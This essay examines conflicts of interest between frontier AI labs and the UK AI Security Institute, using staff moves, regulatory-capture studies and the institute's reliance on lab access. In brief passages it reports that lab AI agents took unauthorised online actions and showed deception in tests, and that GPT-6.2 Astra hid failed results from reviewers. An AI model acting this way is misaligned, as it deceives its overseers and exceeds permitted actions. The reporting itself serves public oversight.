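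For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and had to avoid subjects that conflicted with his time as Prime Minister. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) set similar limits for Booth-Smith. Booth-Smith also could not use contacts he had made in other governments to win business for Anthropic. The committee told him not to engage directly with the British government for the company, although the government could still approach him.

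These conditions are much clearer than anything published about Clifford's departure. But although Anthropic promised that other staff would do the lobbying, outsiders can't see what Sunak tells those colleagues in private. A ban on using privileged information, which has no end date, covers part of that problem, but it relies on Sunak and the company to observe it. Nothing in the published advice or the coverage of Clifford's move suggests that either man broke his conditions.

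The two-year limits ended in the summer of 2026, shortly before Clifford joined. Parliament's rules still forbid MPs and members of the House of Lords, including Booth-Smith, from lobbying for pay.

Companies value former politicians and chiefs of staff mainly for their access and political judgement. Leung had some of both by September 2026, after 13 months advising prime ministers. But an AI lab would probably value her more for what AISI had learned about rival labs' models, and a lobbying ban would not protect that information.

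### David Sacks and Paul Christiano

American law treats financial conflicts more severely than the British system does, at least on paper. A federal official can commit a crime by working on a matter that affects their own investments. But the government can waive the restriction, as it did for David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

Sacks sold some holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In December 2025, while he held those investments, he helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. OpenAI, Google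 and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months for such a measure.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that Sacks's judgement worried him more than the conflicts did. Bannon thought Sacks cared about the industry's dominance and ignored public safety.

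Sacks's sales may well have been expensive, but that doesn't settle whether his remaining investments could influence him. A waiver is a decision to accept that risk and does not reduce it. The US government did at least disclose the waivers and holdings publicly, while journalists had to use freedom of information law to get the full list of Clifford's holdings. The concern about both men was their stake in the whole industry as investors, and Leung is not known to have such a stake.

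Paul Christiano's career is much closer to Leung's. He led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, which means making them behave as people intend, and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he would design and run tests of frontier models. When he took the post, he gave up his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

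The reported objections had much more to do with his links to effective altruism than with money. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign if he got the job. They feared that his ties to the movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and puts great weight on catastrophic risks from AI, would compromise the agency's objectivity. Giving up the seat at Anthropic removed a formal tie to a company he would be testing, but it could not resolve that concern.

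Christiano left OpenAI about three years before he entered government, while Leung moved directly from the company. He therefore had more distance from OpenAI, although he had kept a role at one of its rivals. Leung also had connections to effective altruism, including her 2018 talk at one of its conferences, but searches found no report that AISI staff objected to her appointment.

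## Do people who come from industry favour it once in government?

Research on other industries gives some reason to worry about officials' beliefs, as some people reportedly did when Paul Christiano was appointed, and at least as much reason to worry about the jobs officials hope to get next. AISI also relies on companies for access to unreleased models, which could make it more lenient towards them even if nobody there had ever worked for a frontier lab.

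### Why governments hire from the labs

Frontier models are difficult to test well without experience of how companies build and test them. If AISI is testing whether a model can break into a company's network and the evaluators give it poor tools or too little time, it will fail, and their report will make it look safer than it is. Someone who has run such tests at a lab is more likely to spot the mistake. They also know what to ask companies for, such as a version of the model without its safeguards, and can tell when an answer leaves something out.

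A government without such people has to rely on what companies tell it. Britain was close to that position in mid-2023, when Hogarth found one AI researcher in the science department. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung said she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued in a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that scientists inside government can understand AI systems as they develop, "not after the fact".

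*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and with bringing top technical staff into government for less than the private sector pays. Several other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. A team with no lab experience would probably have taken much longer to achieve this, though there is no such team to compare it with.

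The argument for hiring from AI labs is stronger for evaluators than for a prime minister's adviser, who has to weigh safety against growth, jobs and public services. Lab experience helps with only part of that. The argument is also weaker now than in 2023, because Britain has more people outside the labs who can check AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of jobs in that field at 12,500.

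### How policy can tilt without anyone breaking a rule

Former lab staff may work hard on biological weapons and loss of human control, which the labs study too, and think less about whether a few companies should have so much power. They may also assume that more capable models are coming whatever governments do. They could be right on both points, but a team is unlikely to question an assumption that all its members share.

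Narrow recruitment makes this worse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the organisations that grew up around AISI and the Bletchley summit include GovAI, which Leung helped to found, and Faculty, in which Hogarth and Clifford both held shares. Such overlap is common in small specialist fields and doesn't show that anyone got a job or a contract unfairly. But it probably makes it harder for someone with a very different view of AI to get hired or heard.

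The prospect of going back to industry can also influence officials without any agreement. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) compares future jobs with bribes. A bribe requires an explicit deal, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas an official hoping for a job only has to notice whom companies have hired before and how those people behaved in office. There may be no evidence for an investigator to find, so ordinary anti-corruption measures do little to prevent it.

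De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that closing the revolving door has drawbacks. For AISI, the obvious one is that recruitment would be harder, because few engineers would take a government salary for two years if the job then barred them from the companies that do the most advanced work in their field.

### Evidence from nursing homes, patents and securities law

Data on government inspectors of Australian nursing homes allow a comparison between officials who come from an industry and officials who hope to join it. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) analysed these data in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*. Among the inspectors, they found three separate attitudes that people tend to lump together as regulatory capture, the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes had in meeting standards, and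 being less tough about enforcement.

Inspectors who had once been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. An industry background made no such difference to the other two attitudes, but the hope of a future industry job did. That link could run the other way, since inspectors who already like the industry are more likely to want to work in it. The findings also concern only attitudes, and a sympathetic inspector may still fail a bad home.

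The finding about former managers is the closest of these to Leung's situation. But an inspector can favour a home by not enforcing a standard, and AISI has no standards to enforce. Its staff could favour a company only in less visible ways, such as describing a test result mildly or leaving out a test the company's model might fail. An adviser could tell the Prime Minister that a law can wait, and the public would probably never hear of it.

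There is stronger evidence that future jobs can change official decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it lowered the quality of the patents issued, as measured by citations. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. This is hard to explain by friendship or shared beliefs, which don't change with a firm's hiring plans.

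But US securities lawyers mostly did the opposite. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who left for private law firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, the reverse of what we would expect if they had been going easy on defendants to please future employers. The likely reason is that law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win.

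The difference between the two groups may reflect what their next employers want. A lab hiring a security tester probably wants someone good at breaking models, so an ambitious tester at AISI has a reason to be tough on them. An adviser's work is mostly private and does little to build a reputation for toughness, so advisers may be more like the patent examiners. Leung held both kinds of post for 13 months, so these studies don't support a single prediction even for her.

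The studies also cover officials who make many similar decisions, which researchers can count and compare. AISI publishes far fewer reports, and each model it tests differs from the last. Favouritism could be as common there as at the patent office and still be undetectable in the data.

### Research on AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy has paid more attention to companies' influence in general than to the careers of individual officials. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems the government takes up. Thirteen described advocacy, ten described industry influence on academic research, and nine described control of information by companies. Seven mentioned officials' deference to people with high status in the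 industry. The revolving door was not among the channels the experts named most often.

Those interviews record what experts believed at an early stage of AI policy, and 17 people are too few to show how common any of these practices was. Wei and colleagues recommended that governments build up their own technical expertise and adopt stronger ethics and transparency rules. Hiring from labs, as the UK government did with Leung, can help build that expertise, but without such rules the public has little way to judge the risks.

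Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) put more weight on the technology itself, arguing in *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?* that large technology companies gain political influence from their control of AI and the infrastructure behind it, and use that influence mainly in their own interest. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure bias in any agency. If they are right, a government would still depend on the labs even if it hired nobody from them.

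AISI's history fits that argument. According to The Star, the institute originated in a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. So the companies were already influencing the government's view of AI before Leung joined it, which is a form of agenda-setting even if their warnings were sincere and correct.

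### AISI's dependence on the companies

The government signed voluntary cooperation agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They cover much more than testing. The OpenAI agreement, for example, covers sharing technical information with AISI, plans for AI in public services and possible investment in British data centres. A harsh finding about a company could therefore cause trouble for ministers who want its investment or products, and for evaluators who want access to its next model.

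AISI can get very deep access under such voluntary arrangements. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which outsiders using the public versions could not have run. Staff put the models in a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, and both Astra models found a way through.

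The companies benefit too. AISI's staff find weaknesses that a company can fix before release, and a government test makes a company's own safety claims more believable. This gives the companies reasons to continue even when some findings are embarrassing. But the institute has no legal power to make them share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and in September 2026 it had to manage without access to a model.

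Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. Similar American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

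Politico published a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report, and an American one said the policy applied to every new frontier model. That doesn't quite fit with AISI having tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, the week of its release. OpenAI may have shared the model before the request or after an American review. Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't clear how much of the decision was its own.

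The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report.

Anthropic held the model back from AISI despite personal connections between the company and the UK government, evidently giving more weight to a request from the White House. Leung was still AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser throughout September. Anthropic already employed Sunak and his former chief of staff, and Clifford's job there became public the day after the launch. If such relationships determined how the two sides dealt with each other, Anthropic should have been among the last companies to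 hold a model back.

The episode is strong evidence that AISI depends on the companies and on Washington, but not that it changed a finding to please them. Some evidence against that came a month earlier, when the institute found that AI agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online. Scientific American covered the findings under the headline *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Leung was chief technology officer at the time. The findings embarrassed her former employer and its main rival, but OpenAI still let AISI test its next flagship model.

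Access can also restrict what an evaluator publishes. The Labour MP Liam Byrne told Burnham at a committee hearing on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne posted the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A company may have good security reasons for removing details, but readers cannot check those reasons without seeing what it removed.

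### The November letter

AISI's letter to Burnham of 29 November looks at first like a clear sign of independence from industry, because it gives warnings that no company would put in an advertisement. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told him that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that this was highly uncertain. They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

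But the labs' leaders were giving similar warnings. Anthropic's chief executive had called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". Burnham told the committee that he intervened partly because of AISI's advice and partly because of talks with the labs, some of which had said that intervention was needed. A message that the companies largely agree with is a poor test of whether AISI can stand up to them. A public recommendation that they opposed would be a better test.

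In the letter, the directors used evidence from both AISI and the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. To show how far AI was already building AI, the directors used the companies' figures. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AISI can test a model that a company gives it, but it can't measure from outside how much of Anthropic's work AI leads.

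The letter is weaker evidence still about Leung. She did not sign it, and by then she had left both full-time jobs.

To be independent of companies, AISI also has to answer to someone else, and Parliament has had difficulty holding it to account. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July to meet the institute and still had no confirmation almost two months later. The delay may be due to workload, but a body that has to keep companies willing to cooperate should be quick to let MPs question it.

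### Personal ties or dependence?

Personal ties and institutional dependence would affect AISI's work in different ways. If Leung's past had influenced it, the institute would likely have treated OpenAI more leniently than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, especially on questions she handled herself, and the gap would likely have narrowed when she stepped out of a decision or left. If dependence is the problem, AISI would likely be lenient with every company whose models it needs, whoever is in charge, and most lenient when negotiating access to a new model.

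AISI can test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without a company's permission. If its staff reported similar weaknesses more bluntly in these models than in ones that companies had lent them, that would suggest that relying on companies for access was affecting their work. The comparison would have to account for differences in the models' abilities and in how easily users can remove their safeguards.

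Leung's departure from her full-time posts is a less useful test because she is still vice-chair. The dispute over American models also happened at almost the same time, so either event could explain any change in AISI's reports after September.

Burnham has proposed independent checks on developers, possibly by experts working inside the labs. A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on the labs' goodwill, but it would not stop former colleagues from trusting each other too much, and experts based inside a lab might come to share its outlook. Publishing recusals would help with personal ties but would not stop a company from withholding its next model. It would help with both problems if AISI stated in each report whether the company had seen a draft, what changes it had asked for, and which of them AISI had made.
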